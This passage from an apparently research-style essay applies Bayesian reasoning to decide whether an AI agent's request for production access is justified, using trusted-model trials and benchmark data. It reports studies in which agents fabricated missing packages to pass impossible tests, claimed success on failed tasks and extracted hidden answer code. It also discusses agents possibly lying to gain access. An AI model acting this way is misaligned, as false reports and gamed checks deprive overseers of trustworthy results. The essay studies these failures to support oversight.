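Checks sometimes miss things, so the shop should allow for the possibility that a reported success is false. Let f be the probability that a trial ends in an undetected false success when the necessity claim is true. When the claim is false, the probability of a reported success is roughly q, leaving aside the few false successes that can happen then too. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

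likelihood ratio of a reported success = f / q

The table shows how far a reported success lowers the shop's belief in the claim if it starts at 50%.

| Sensitivity (q) | Belief afterwards if f is 2% | Belief afterwards if f is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 16.7% | 2.0% |

A false-success rate of 2% hardly matters when q is 0.5, but when q is 0.1 it leaves a one in six chance that the agent was right. A weak model's success needs a closer audit because the model rarely produces real successes, so false ones make up a larger share of those it reports. An audit that caught nine out of ten false successes, and rejected no real ones, would move the shop from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one.

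Earlier failures also affect the shop's belief in the claim, but only until an engineer confirms that the fix is real. Suppose the attempts are independent, and that q is 0.1 and f is 2% for each one. A reported success on the first attempt leaves the belief at 16.7%. If the success is instead reported on the sixth attempt, after five failures, the belief ends at about 23%, because the failures had slightly raised it.

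### How often agents pass without doing the task

Published rates of cheating range from a fraction of a percent to 100% of runs. The lowest come from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which searched the logs of its evaluations for cheating. It found that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. In its examples, the models had mostly found solutions or newer versions of the code online. This is less of a risk with a bug that exists only in one shop's private code.

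*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) audited 1,393 runs in which seven coding agents added features to a numerical computing library or reorganised its code. The agents wrote some of the tests that decided whether they passed, so an agent could pass by writing tests that checked nothing. Two AI judges looked for such tests, for existing tests that an agent had weakened, and for changes with no real content. They flagged at most 1.5% of runs for each of five agents, but 5.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17.0% for Qwen3-Coder, the two agents with the lowest pass rates. These percentages are not direct estimates of f, because they include failed runs and the judges did not check whether the code was correct. They do suggest that the weakest agents' passes need the most careful checking.

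Both audits mainly concern tasks that a competent person could do, whereas the probability f concerns tasks that nobody can honestly complete without the permission. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, comes much closer to measuring f. The agents had to set up software so that its tests would run and pass. The software needed a package (a ready-made component) that the agents had no legitimate way of obtaining, so any run that passed was a false success. In one case, the package was on a company server that they could not reach.

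Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each passed all 16 runs. Agents typically passed by writing a substitute for the missing package. If the shop's trusted model behaved like this, it might invent orders, present them as real, and show that its program handles them correctly. If f were 100%, a reported success would be no evidence for the claim, so the shop's belief in it would stay at 50%.

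Some changes to the instructions and tools made a large difference, but several obvious ones had no effect. Each figure is the number of false successes out of 16 runs.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A written policy against gaming the tests | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
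| A direct instruction to stop and explain, and not to write a replacement | 3 | 0 |
| The direct instruction and the reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

In an earlier comparison, Matter asked agents to report whether the tests passed rather than to make them pass. The agents still fabricated the package in all 24 runs on the impossible tasks.

The direct instruction did not seem to make the models give up too soon, since they completed a possible control task in all eight runs of every condition. That is reassuring about q, but success on one task that the models always solve is weak evidence about harder ones. The remedy's effect also depended on the surrounding software. In Repo2Run, an existing agent for setting up software, Qwen3.5-Plus still passed 13 of 16 impossible runs with the new instruction and reporting tool. It stopped only when Matter replaced the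 original prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests.

Sixteen clean runs are too few to show that f is as low as 2%. At the usual 95% confidence level, they are compatible with a rate of up to about 17%, and ruling out a rate above 2% would take around 150 clean runs.

The shop can at least check for a serious problem with false reports of success by giving the trusted model some tasks that certainly require production data, such as listing the past customers who overpaid. It should also tell the model before every trial that "I could not do this" is an acceptable answer.

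It is unclear whether weak or strong models are more prone to false success. Yan and Kjolstad's judges flagged the weakest agents most often. But CAISI describes research using deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks, in which some leading models cheated in most cases and more capable models generally cheated more. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, separates wrong solutions that pass because the tests are inadequate from those that pass because the agent exploited something. Weak models may produce more of the first kind and strong models more of the second, which could explain the differing findings. If so, an engineer auditing a weak model should mainly check whether the result does what it appears to do, and spend less time looking for exploits.

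### Can a weaker model find what a stronger one missed?

Benchmarks that give the same tasks to many models suggest that weaker models can do some tasks that stronger ones can't. A trusted model might therefore succeed even where a stronger agent had made a real effort and failed. If weaker models could do only a subset of what stronger ones can, a trial would be useful only when the requesting agent had exaggerated or had not really tried, because an agent that had tried everything it could think of would already have covered anything the trusted model might find.

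*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models recognise what kind of problem a professional situation presents. For example, a job candidate who mentions a rival offer may be bluffing, and a model fails if it takes the offer at face value. The comparison is useful because finding another way to do a task often depends on seeing the problem differently. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Embodied Agent Arena, which includes planning tasks such as household jobs in simulated homes. In *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents controlled simulated robots, mostly with only sensor readings and no chance to start again.

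| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the top agent | Missed by the top agent but solved by another | Other agents compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KWBench | 223 | 61 | 55 | 15 |
| TensorBench | 199 | 129 | 39 | 1 |
| Embodied Agent Arena, planning | 157 | 126 | 16 | 9 |
| Embodied First Exam, realistic setting | 456 | 153 | 68 | 7 |

On KWBench, GPT-5.4 came second and passed 21 tasks that the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, missed. On TensorBench, the second-best agent solved more than half of the 70 tasks that the best one failed.

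Most of the extra successes came from models close to the top. In the Embodied Agent Arena, Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked second in planning, supplied 11 of the 16, and the other eight models supplied five. In the Embodied First Exam, two strong agents solved 64 tests that the leader, GPT-6 Astra, failed. The five weaker agents solved 69 tests, but only four of those were tests that none of the top three had solved. On KWBench, the bottom eight of 16 models passed three tasks that no model in the top eight had passed: a hostage negotiation, a pharmacy case and a problem with a company's reputation. A trusted model ranked just below the requesting agent therefore seems much more likely to solve a task the agent failed than a model ranked far below it.

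Luck probably explains some of these differences. In both robot studies, each agent attempted each task only once. Maloo ran every model three times but reported only each model's best overall run, and does not rule out measurement noise. Wang and colleagues repeated some tests with GPT-6 Astra under nearly the same conditions, and it solved between 14% and 19% of its earlier failures, depending on the kind of failure. If those rates held for all 303 tests it failed, it would solve roughly 40 to 60 of them on a second attempt, not far short of the 64 that the two other strong agents solved. Wang and colleagues also left out tasks that a smaller model from GPT-6 Astra's family could solve, which may have made GPT-6 Astra look weaker than it is.

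If the trusted model fixed the invoices through a lucky guess, the fix still works, and it still shows that more access wasn't necessary. Luck does matter to a shop that wants to estimate q for its next trial. The rates in the table are not forecasts for trial runs, because none of these benchmarks selected tasks because the top agent had asked for more access. Real requests may include more tasks that are impossible without it, or more that the agent gave up on early.

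### How the requesting agent might reply

When the shop shows the requesting agent the corrected program, the agent may reply that production access would have made the work faster. That may well be true, but the budget in the claim already allowed for slower work.

The agent might instead reply that it can do the task without the extra access, but less reliably. Extra access can improve reliability. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra look up the exact state of every object and restart without limit, its success rate on 391 robot tasks rose from 28% to 68%. The access was very valuable, but some of the tasks didn't require it.

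Reliability matters little after a valid success if the shop needs to fix the bug only once, but it matters a lot for a job that the agent will repeat every week. The shop can test reliability by running the trusted model repeatedly with and without the extra access. Six runs of each would not settle much. Even if the model succeeded in all six runs with access and only three without it, a gap at least that large in favour of access would appear by chance about 9% of the time if access made no difference.

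The requesting agent's most serious reply is that the real task differs from the one in the trial, so the trusted model's success may not be valid. The agent may be right. For example, it may have noticed in the code that orders placed before a certain year follow a different discount rule, and staging has no such orders. The shop should ask it to describe the difference precisely enough for an engineer to add it to the copy. The engineer can then invent a few old orders and run the corrected program on them. If the totals are wrong, the shop has found a fault in its trial, and if they are right, this reply fails too.

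An agent could name another difference between the trial and production after every success. The shop could test each new claim if it thought it worth the trouble, but none would make the original claim true. The shop should be more patient with a specific objection that an engineer can check than with a general complaint that production is always different.

### What a refuted claim says about intent

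An agent can make a false claim without lying. Peng had studied BookStack's documentation, had nothing to gain, and still classed the page restoration as impossible through the API. The leading agents in the benchmarks failed many tasks that others solved. The models that Luo and colleagues asked about their tools were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

How much a refutation should raise suspicion depends on how often honest agents are wrong. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent is dishonest, and that a dishonest agent's claims would always be false. A refutation raises that chance to about 3% if 30% of an honest agent's claims are also false, and to about 34% if only 2% are. These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the error rate for real requests, but Luo and colleagues' result suggests that 30% is more realistic than 2%.

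The shop should be equally careful about accusing the trusted model if its success turns out to be false. AISI uses the label "cheating" in its evaluations without necessarily implying that a model meant to deceive. In two of the runs that Matter examined, the agent mentioned the rule against writing a replacement package, then described the replacement as part of the job and wrote it anyway. Matter points out that such logs show what an agent wrote before it acted, which may not explain why it acted. Whatever the reason, a model that does this needs closer checking in later trials.

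The requesting agent's log could be better evidence of intent than the refutation itself. If the agent never looked at the rounding code, it probably missed the fault. If it found the double rounding, corrected it in staging, saw the right totals and then reported that it could not continue without production access, the shop has a much stronger reason to suspect deception.

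## What it shows when the trusted model fails

Suppose all six of the trusted model's attempts end without a program that produces the right totals. The bug may be impossible to fix without production access, or it may be fixable without that access but too hard for the trusted model. Since either could explain the failures, they support the agent's claim only to the extent that they would have been unlikely if the claim were false.

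### One failure

If we ignore false successes, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − q), where q is the trial's sensitivity. The table shows the shop's belief in the claim after one failure, if that belief was 50% before the trial.

| Sensitivity (q) | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 91% |

Undetected false successes hardly change these figures. At a rate of 2%, they lower the ratio for a q of 0.5 from 2 to 1.96.

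The ratio rises slowly at first and then very fast. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 nearly doubles it, while raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten. A failure is therefore strong evidence only when it comes from a model that hardly ever fails at feasible tasks of the same kind.

Many models are far below that level. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on very long, repetitive computer jobs. People completed 82.6% of the tasks. The best agent, GPT-5.4, completed 11.5%, and no other agent reached 3%. On jobs like these, a failure by the best agent would have a ratio of only about 1.1.

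### Why six failures are not six pieces of evidence

The six attempts are all at the same task, so the shop can't treat them as independent. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, all six would fail only one time in 64. The likelihood ratio would then be 64, and the shop's belief that the agent needs more access would rise from 50% to 98.5%.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) model each task as having a fixed, usually unknown, probability of success for a given agent. Repeating the task can change the outcome but not that probability. A q of 0.5 could mean that the model solves every feasible task half the time, or that it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, a second failure on the same task gives no new information.

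METR found something in between. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the shop's trusted model behaves like this on feasible tasks, and that it solves the mixed third half the time. If the claim is false, the probability of n failures in a row is then:

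P(n failures) = 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ

For one failure this is 1/2, the same as before. For six it is 0.339, which gives a ratio of 2.95 instead of 64.

| Failures in a row | Ratio if attempts are independent | Belief afterwards | Ratio with METR's thirds | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66.7% | 2 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 80.0% | 2.4 | 70.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 88.9% | 2.67 | 72.7% |
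| 6 | 64 | 98.5% | 2.95 | 74.7% |

If the trusted model never solves a third of feasible tasks, no number of failures can push the ratio above 3 or belief in the agent's claim above 75%, because the disputed task may be in that third. Repeats are still worth running because one may succeed. Six attempts would solve 66% of feasible tasks, compared with 50% for one.

The limit of 3 is approximate because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, a model that has never solved a task may still have some chance of solving it. A model that solves a task one time in ten would fail all six attempts 53% of the time. The third of METR's tasks with no successes therefore probably includes a few like this, and a very long series of failures would be slightly stronger evidence than the table suggests.

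### Reading the ratio from published results

Many benchmarks report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If all the tasks are feasible, pass@k is the sensitivity of a trial with k attempts, and the ratio after k failures is 1/(1 − pass@k), whether or not the attempts are independent.

In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on the rules of computer games, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 45.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 62.5% at least once in three attempts. At these rates, if the model always fails when a task requires more access, three failures are about 2.7 times as likely when the access is needed as when it isn't. Treating the attempts as independent would give a ratio of 6.1.

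Repeated attempts are more informative in some kinds of work. *Bank-World* (2026) had four models attempt 25 banking tasks eight times each. Each model had 5 to 8 tasks that it never fully passed and 11 to 19 with mixed results. Eight failures would therefore be 3.1 to 5 times as likely on an impossible task as on a possible one, or more if some of the unsolved tasks were impossible.

When a model succeeds in some runs of a task and fails in others, the failures often come from lapses. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs of each task. Results were mixed in 30.6% of the 876 combinations of model and task. When a failed run left out a required step, the same model often performed it in another run of the same task. For ten of the models, this was true of more than half of the missing steps.

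A model that scores higher on single attempts isn't necessarily better for a trial that allows several. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b with a version trained further on business tasks. The trained version did better on average in all five business settings, by 4 to 15 percentage points. The two did not differ significantly in the share of tasks they solved at least once in five attempts, and after 20 attempts they were almost indistinguishable. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

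If the shop measures q on its own past bugs, it should also avoid counting repeated runs on the same bug as separate bugs. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, this mistake made the margin of error almost three times too small. One run on each of fifty old bugs is a much better guide to the next bug than ten runs on each of five.

### Eight failures by a small model

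Nguyen ran the small open model Gemma 4 E4B eight times on each of 128 coding tasks. The tasks came from real software projects, and each had a reference solution that passed the tests, so all were feasible. The model solved 10 tasks in all eight runs, 35 in only some, and 83 in none.

If this were the shop's trusted model and the invoice bug were a similar task, the model would fail all eight runs 65% of the time even if the agent's claim were false. Eight failures would be about 1.5 times as likely (128/83) if the claim were true as if it were false, which would raise the shop's belief in the claim from 50% to about 61%. A shop that treated the runs as independent, each with the average success rate of 19.5%, would have calculated a ratio of 5.7 and a belief of 85%.

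More attempts did not help much. Nguyen also ran two modified versions of the agent four times each on the same tasks. Of the 83 tasks that the original version never solved, the modified versions solved seven, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs. The other 76 remained unsolved after all 16 attempts, which gives a ratio of 1.7. In another experiment, Nguyen ran five versions of the prompt four times each on 231 different tasks. The model failed all 20 runs on 135 of them, and the ratio is again 1.7.

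These results don't rule out that the model had some chance of solving the unsolved tasks. Nguyen notes that a model with a one in ten chance of solving a task in each run would fail all eight runs 43% of the time. The modified versions succeeded only a few times, about as often as an unchanged agent would on such tasks.

Nguyen also compared E4B with a larger model from the same family, Gemma 4 31B, on 26 tasks. E4B solved five of them at least once in six runs. The larger model solved the same five and six more. On each of those six additional tasks, an organization using E4B as its trusted model would have seen it fail all six runs, even though a closely related model could do the task.

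These figures come from one small model in one set of agent software, and a stronger trusted model would normally give higher ratios. Nguyen's tasks from the same project also tended to succeed or fail together. Among the larger projects, the model's success rate ranged from 7% to 34%, so even an accurate average could mislead a shop whose billing program is unusually easy or hard to work on.

### What a control run adds

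A control run can help to show whether the missing permission or some other part of the work defeated the model.

A failed trial is stronger evidence for the agent's claim if the trusted model has already solved the task with the permission in a control run. Using METR's thirds, suppose the model always solves a third of tasks, solves another third half the time, and never solves the rest. Suppose also that, if the claim is false, the model is as likely to solve the task without the permission as with it. A successful control run rules out the tasks the model never solves. It also makes the task twice as likely to be one the model always solves as one it solves half the time, because the always-solved tasks produce twice as many successes. If the claim is false, the trial then fails with probability 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. If the claim is true, the trial always fails, so a failure is six times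 as likely as it would be if the claim were false. Without a control run, it is twice as likely.

If the control run fails, there is a 2/3 chance that the task is one the model never solves, and a 1/3 chance that it is one the model fails half the time. The trial would then probably fail even if the claim were false, with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 5/6. A failed trial is therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

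| Control runs | Trial runs | Likelihood ratio | Belief from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 failure | 2 | 67% |
| 1 failure | 1 failure | 1.2 | 55% |
| 6 failures | 6 failures | 1.02 | 50% |
| 1 success | 1 failure | 6 | 86% |
| 1 success | 6 failures | 192 | 99.5% |

When the model fails six times with production access and six times without it, the shop learns that this model can't fix the bug, but almost nothing about whether the access is necessary. The shop needs a better model or an engineer.

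The last row looks close to proof only if we assume that the other route is no harder. One control success has ruled out the possibility that limited the earlier ratio to 3, so on that assumption each further failure without the permission doubles the ratio.

### When the other route is harder

People and agents often ask for a permission because it makes a job easier. If the trusted model has access to real orders, it can pick an invoice with a wrong total and trace it through the program. If it has only the staging database, it must guess which combination of discounts causes the fault and invent an order with those discounts. A model might manage to trace a real invoice every time and never think of inventing an order.

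Let h be the probability that the other route exists but is beyond the trusted model, given that the claim is false and the control run succeeded. The ratio for one failed trial becomes:

likelihood ratio = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/6)

If h is 0, the ratio is 6 as before. It falls to 2.7 if h is 0.25 and to 1.7 if h is 0.5. Repeating the trial can't raise the ratio above 1/h, so with h at 0.25, the ratio of 192 in the table falls to 3.9.

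Nobody seems to have measured h for disputed permissions, but there are many examples of one route to a result being much harder than another. In *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026), an agent took 60 calls to read the emails about a damaged order by clicking through a mail program, and 12 with a tool that fetched the mailbox directly. In another task, an agent tried to export a diagram as a PNG image through a program's menus. It clicked between two menu items, opened the wrong panel, and was still trying to cancel when it reached the limit on calls. With a direct export tool, the agent wrote the image in one call. An operator who treated these two runs as a trial and a control might have concluded that the tool was necessary, even though the menus could also export the image.

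The quality of a route's documentation can affect whether an agent succeeds. Peng gave agents 58 tasks that they could do through the software's API. They completed 56, but only 50 when the same API was documented less well. If the shop has described its production database carefully and its staging database hardly at all, the trusted model may fail because it lacks that information.

Removing a tool can also change an agent's behaviour in ways that have little to do with whether the task is possible without it. *AlphaDiana* (2026) removed the tools, and the instructions that went with them, from two sets of agent software, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, and tested both on mathematics and science questions. Average accuracy fell in three of four comparisons with ZeroClaw but rose in three of four with OpenCode. In one case, the model Kimi had four attempts at each of 30 mathematics problems. It solved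 all 30 at least once with tools, but only 29 without them. A comparison of averages would have missed this and suggested that the tools did harm, because Kimi gave 116 correct answers without tools and 104 with them.

The shop can reduce h by making the two routes more alike. It could give the trusted model a good description of the staging database and a tool for creating test orders. It could also find past bugs that engineers fixed without production data, and count how often the trusted model solves them with that data but not without it. That share would be a rough estimate of how often a failed trial and a successful control run together lead to the wrong conclusion.

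### How the attempt failed

All these calculations assume that each failed run was a genuine attempt. The shop should read each log to see how the run ended, because some failures should not count and others should count for less.

If the trusted model fails because the environment is broken, it would have failed whether or not the other agent needs more access. The failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence for or against the agent's claim, however often it happens.

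Running out of budget is harder to interpret. If the model used the 20 million tokens named in the claim, it failed on the agreed terms. If the shop had set a lower limit to save money, the run shows only that the model did not finish the task within that limit. What the model was doing at the end also matters. *SHarP* (2026) describes a research agent that had lost its tool for extracting evidence from papers. It kept searching for more papers, collected no evidence, and eventually used up its budget. More tokens would probably not have helped. If the trusted model was still ruling out possible causes of the invoice bug, however, it is worth giving it more tokens.

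Nguyen examined 3,212 unsuccessful runs by Gemma 4 E4B. In 93% of them, the model handed in a change that the tests rejected, and in 7% it handed in nothing. Only 0.4% reached the time limit, so more time would have made almost no difference. The larger Gemma model reached its limit in 12.6% of runs on one set of tasks, so findings about one model may not hold for another.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an agent that does ordinary desktop computer tasks. The agent fully completed 290 of 361 tasks. Of the 71 failures, it reported success in 64, used up its 100-step limit in six, and was stopped by the model provider's content filter in one. It could also declare that it had failed, but it never did in about 9,100 calls. In one run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible and then reported that the task was done.

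A wrong result that the model hands in as finished is the most informative kind of failure, because an engineer can see what is wrong with it. If the model's corrected program gets 38 of the 40 totals right and a typo makes the other two wrong, the failure is evidence against the agent's claim. The engineer can fix the typo and rerun the tests. If all 40 totals are then right, someone has fixed the bug without production access and the claim is false, even though every attempt by the trusted model failed. If the program is wrong because the model never found the part that calculates discounts, the engineer learns something about the model but very little about the task.

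### When a model judges the task impossible

Sometimes the trusted model stops and reports that nobody could do the task without the permission. This looks like support for the requesting agent from an independent source. How much support it gives depends on how often the model makes such reports when they are true and how often it makes them when they are false:

likelihood ratio of a declaration = P(declares impossible if it is) / P(declares impossible if it is not)

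In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a task is feasible, which depends on the task and its environment, from whether an agent succeeds, which also depends on the agent. They made blocked versions of feasible tasks from Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark. In one, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the true obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked tasks, but it also stopped properly, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26.

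The researchers then searched for better agent software for the same model. One version stopped correctly on 93.8% of the blocked tasks and wrongly declared 4.4% of the feasible ones impossible, which would give a ratio of about 21. Another version's rates were 76.6% and 0.7%, which would give a ratio of about 109. Both ratios are probably higher than a trial run would achieve, because the researchers chose the software by its results on the same blocked tasks, and the 0.7% is a single run out of 135.

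The blocked tasks were also easier to judge than a claim that more access is necessary, because an agent can count the records and see that six are missing, while nothing in the staging database shows that no other method exists. The agents did much worse even with real obstacles when they could discover them only during the work. The second version of the software stopped correctly on 44% of such tasks, on a looser measure that did not require the right reason.

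A task may also be infeasible even if the trusted model doesn't declare it so. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed essential tools from 1,036 tasks and told nine models to stop if a required tool was missing. Averaged over four benchmarks, the rate at which models carried on ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9%. When one model planned the work and another carried it out, the rate fell as low as 2.6%, perhaps because the planner had to list what the task required before work began. But the researchers tested these pairs only on the infeasible tasks. A pair that always stopped would have scored a perfect 0%, so the result doesn't show how far to trust a declaration that a task is infeasible.

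Strong models may all use a tool that a task does not require. Cheng and colleagues had three strong models do each task and removed only the tools that every successful run had used. Two people then checked 283 of the altered tasks and found that 15 were not clearly infeasible. In eight, another tool could do the job; for instance, one task had lost a dictionary but kept an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two, the user's request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up. The checkers gave no clear reason for the other five. Each task came with a short, fixed list of tools, whereas an agent with a whole code repository and a test database has far more possible substitutes.

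Models also reach goals that they have already judged impossible. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026), one model reached 43 of the goals it had judged impossible (10.6%), and another reached 18 (13.7%). They reached 21.8% and 28.7%, respectively, of the goals they had not judged impossible. The judgments were associated with a success rate about half as high, but at least one in ten was wrong, and some of the goals the models never reached may also have been possible. The shop should therefore not cancel its remaining attempts just because the model declared the goal impossible in the first one.

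A trusted model with an excellent record of fixing bugs may still be a poor judge of which bugs it could never fix. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask a question. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in only 59.5% of pairs, and the ability to hold back was largely unrelated to the ability to complete tasks.

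Asking for the judgment separately seems to help. The desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues studied never reported failure while working. But before each task, the same underlying model had inspected the computer without changing anything and decided whether the task was feasible. It refused 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks and none of the feasible ones. Asking again may help too. When Chen and colleagues asked an agent to reconsider its judgment of customer service tasks, it corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgments and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones.

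The reason is the most useful part of a declaration because the shop can check it. If the trusted model reports that staging has no orders with two discounts, an engineer can create some and restart the trial. If the task were to list the customers who overpaid, and the model reported that only the production database records what they paid, an engineer could confirm this in a few minutes. That would establish that the agent needs to read the data, whereas failed attempts alone could not, however many there were.

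## How the capability gap weakens a failure

A shop with fifty old billing bugs can measure its trusted model's sensitivity directly. An operator without such a record has to estimate it from published measurements of the model's abilities. These estimates are rough, but they show how quickly a failure loses its value as evidence once the task is long for the model.

### From a time horizon to q

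Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To predict success on other lengths, METR fits a logistic curve, which runs from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that one attempt succeeds, h is the model's time horizon, and t is the time a human professional would take, in the same units. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, β averaged roughly 0.6 on METR's software and research tasks. At that value, doubling the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

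If the disputed task resembles METR's tasks, p can replace q. For example, a trusted model with GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes might attempt a task that would take a person eight hours. The task is 3.5 times as long as the horizon, or 1.81 doublings. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.09, so p is 1/(1 + exp(1.09)), or about 0.25. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 1.34 and raises belief in the claim from 50% to only 57%. A model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at the same task about 65% of the time, and its failure would raise belief from 50% to 74%.

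| Task length for a person | q with a horizon of 2 h 17 min | Ratio of a failure | q with a horizon of 16 h | Ratio of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.87 | 7.8 | 0.97 | 38 |
| 4 hours | 0.38 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| 8 hours | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 2.8 |

If the shop's engineers expect the invoice bug to take half a day, it belongs in the middle row. All these ratios are for a single attempt.

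GPT-5's results allow a check on the slope, β. METR also calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 25 minutes for GPT-5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong). The two horizons together imply a β of about 0.57. Using that instead of 0.6 would change q for the eight-hour task from 0.25 to 0.26.

### Why the estimate can be far off

The length t should be the time a person would need *without* the disputed permission. This is hard to estimate because nobody yet knows whether the task can be done that way. An engineer who says "half a day" is probably assuming access to real orders. If the work would take twice as long with invented orders, the shop should use the bottom row of the table.

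The estimate of q also depends on whose time the shop uses. METR describes its task lengths as closer to the time a new hire or freelance contractor would need than to that of someone familiar with the project. An engineer who knows the billing program may therefore give too low a figure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of forecasts built on time horizons, puts the difference between a generally skilled programmer and a specialist at as much as tenfold. If the engineer's half day corresponds to 40 hours on METR's scale, q for the model with GPT-5's horizon drops from 0.38 to 0.08.

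The price of a task cannot replace the time it takes a person as a measure of difficulty. METR found that the fee for a freelance programming job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. In METR's 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Models have improved at such work since, but a horizon measured on programming tasks is still weak evidence of how a model will do in a trial that consists of clicking through menus.

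For strong models, the horizon is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On an eight-hour task, a horizon of 5.3 hours gives a q of 0.41 and a failure ratio of 1.7, while a horizon of 66 hours gives a q of 0.86 and a failure ratio of 7.2. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, so the right-hand columns of the table are at the limit of what those tasks could reliably measure.

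METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Thinking of another way to do a job may require some of the same judgement, so a time horizon measured on tasks with clear, automatic scoring could overstate how well a trusted model does trial runs.

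Cheating can also inflate the measured horizon. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. In one example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If an operator used a horizon that counted such runs as successes, they would overestimate q and treat a failure as stronger evidence than it is.

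OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents completed tasks from the company's own researchers without help. In October 2026, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks, METR's curve gives a horizon of between 2.5 and 3 hours. So on messy work inside a company, some of the strongest agents of late 2026 performed roughly as the curve predicts for a model with GPT-5's benchmark horizon. The left-hand columns of the table may therefore be more realistic, even for a strong trusted model.

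OpenAI's success rates also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training (a failure ratio of 4.8) to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users (a failure ratio of 1.3). Naam notes that some tasks may have been ambiguous or impossible, in which case the true q for feasible tasks is somewhat higher. OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents.

### A direct estimate from feasible and infeasible tasks

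Peng's study lets us calculate the ratio without a time horizon, because it included tasks that agents could do through an official interface and tasks they couldn't. Peng installed ten open-source applications, including a photo library, a personal finance program and a system for tracking office equipment. Each agent received a goal in plain language and the reference manual for the application's API. It could act only by sending requests through a tool that logged them, and it never saw the database or a reference solution. If no documented command could do the job, the agent was supposed to report that.

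Peng scored each task by checking the application's state afterwards, through both the API and direct database queries. The final analysis included 58 tasks with a suitable command and 19 without one, after Peng removed the BookStack task that an agent had solved unexpectedly.

The following ratios use each model's results as if it were the trusted model. The probability of failure on a feasible task is the share of the 58 feasible tasks that the model failed.

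| Model | Solved with an interface (of 58) | Solved without one (of 19) | Ratio of a failure | Belief from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | 0 | 29 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 0 | 19 | 95% |
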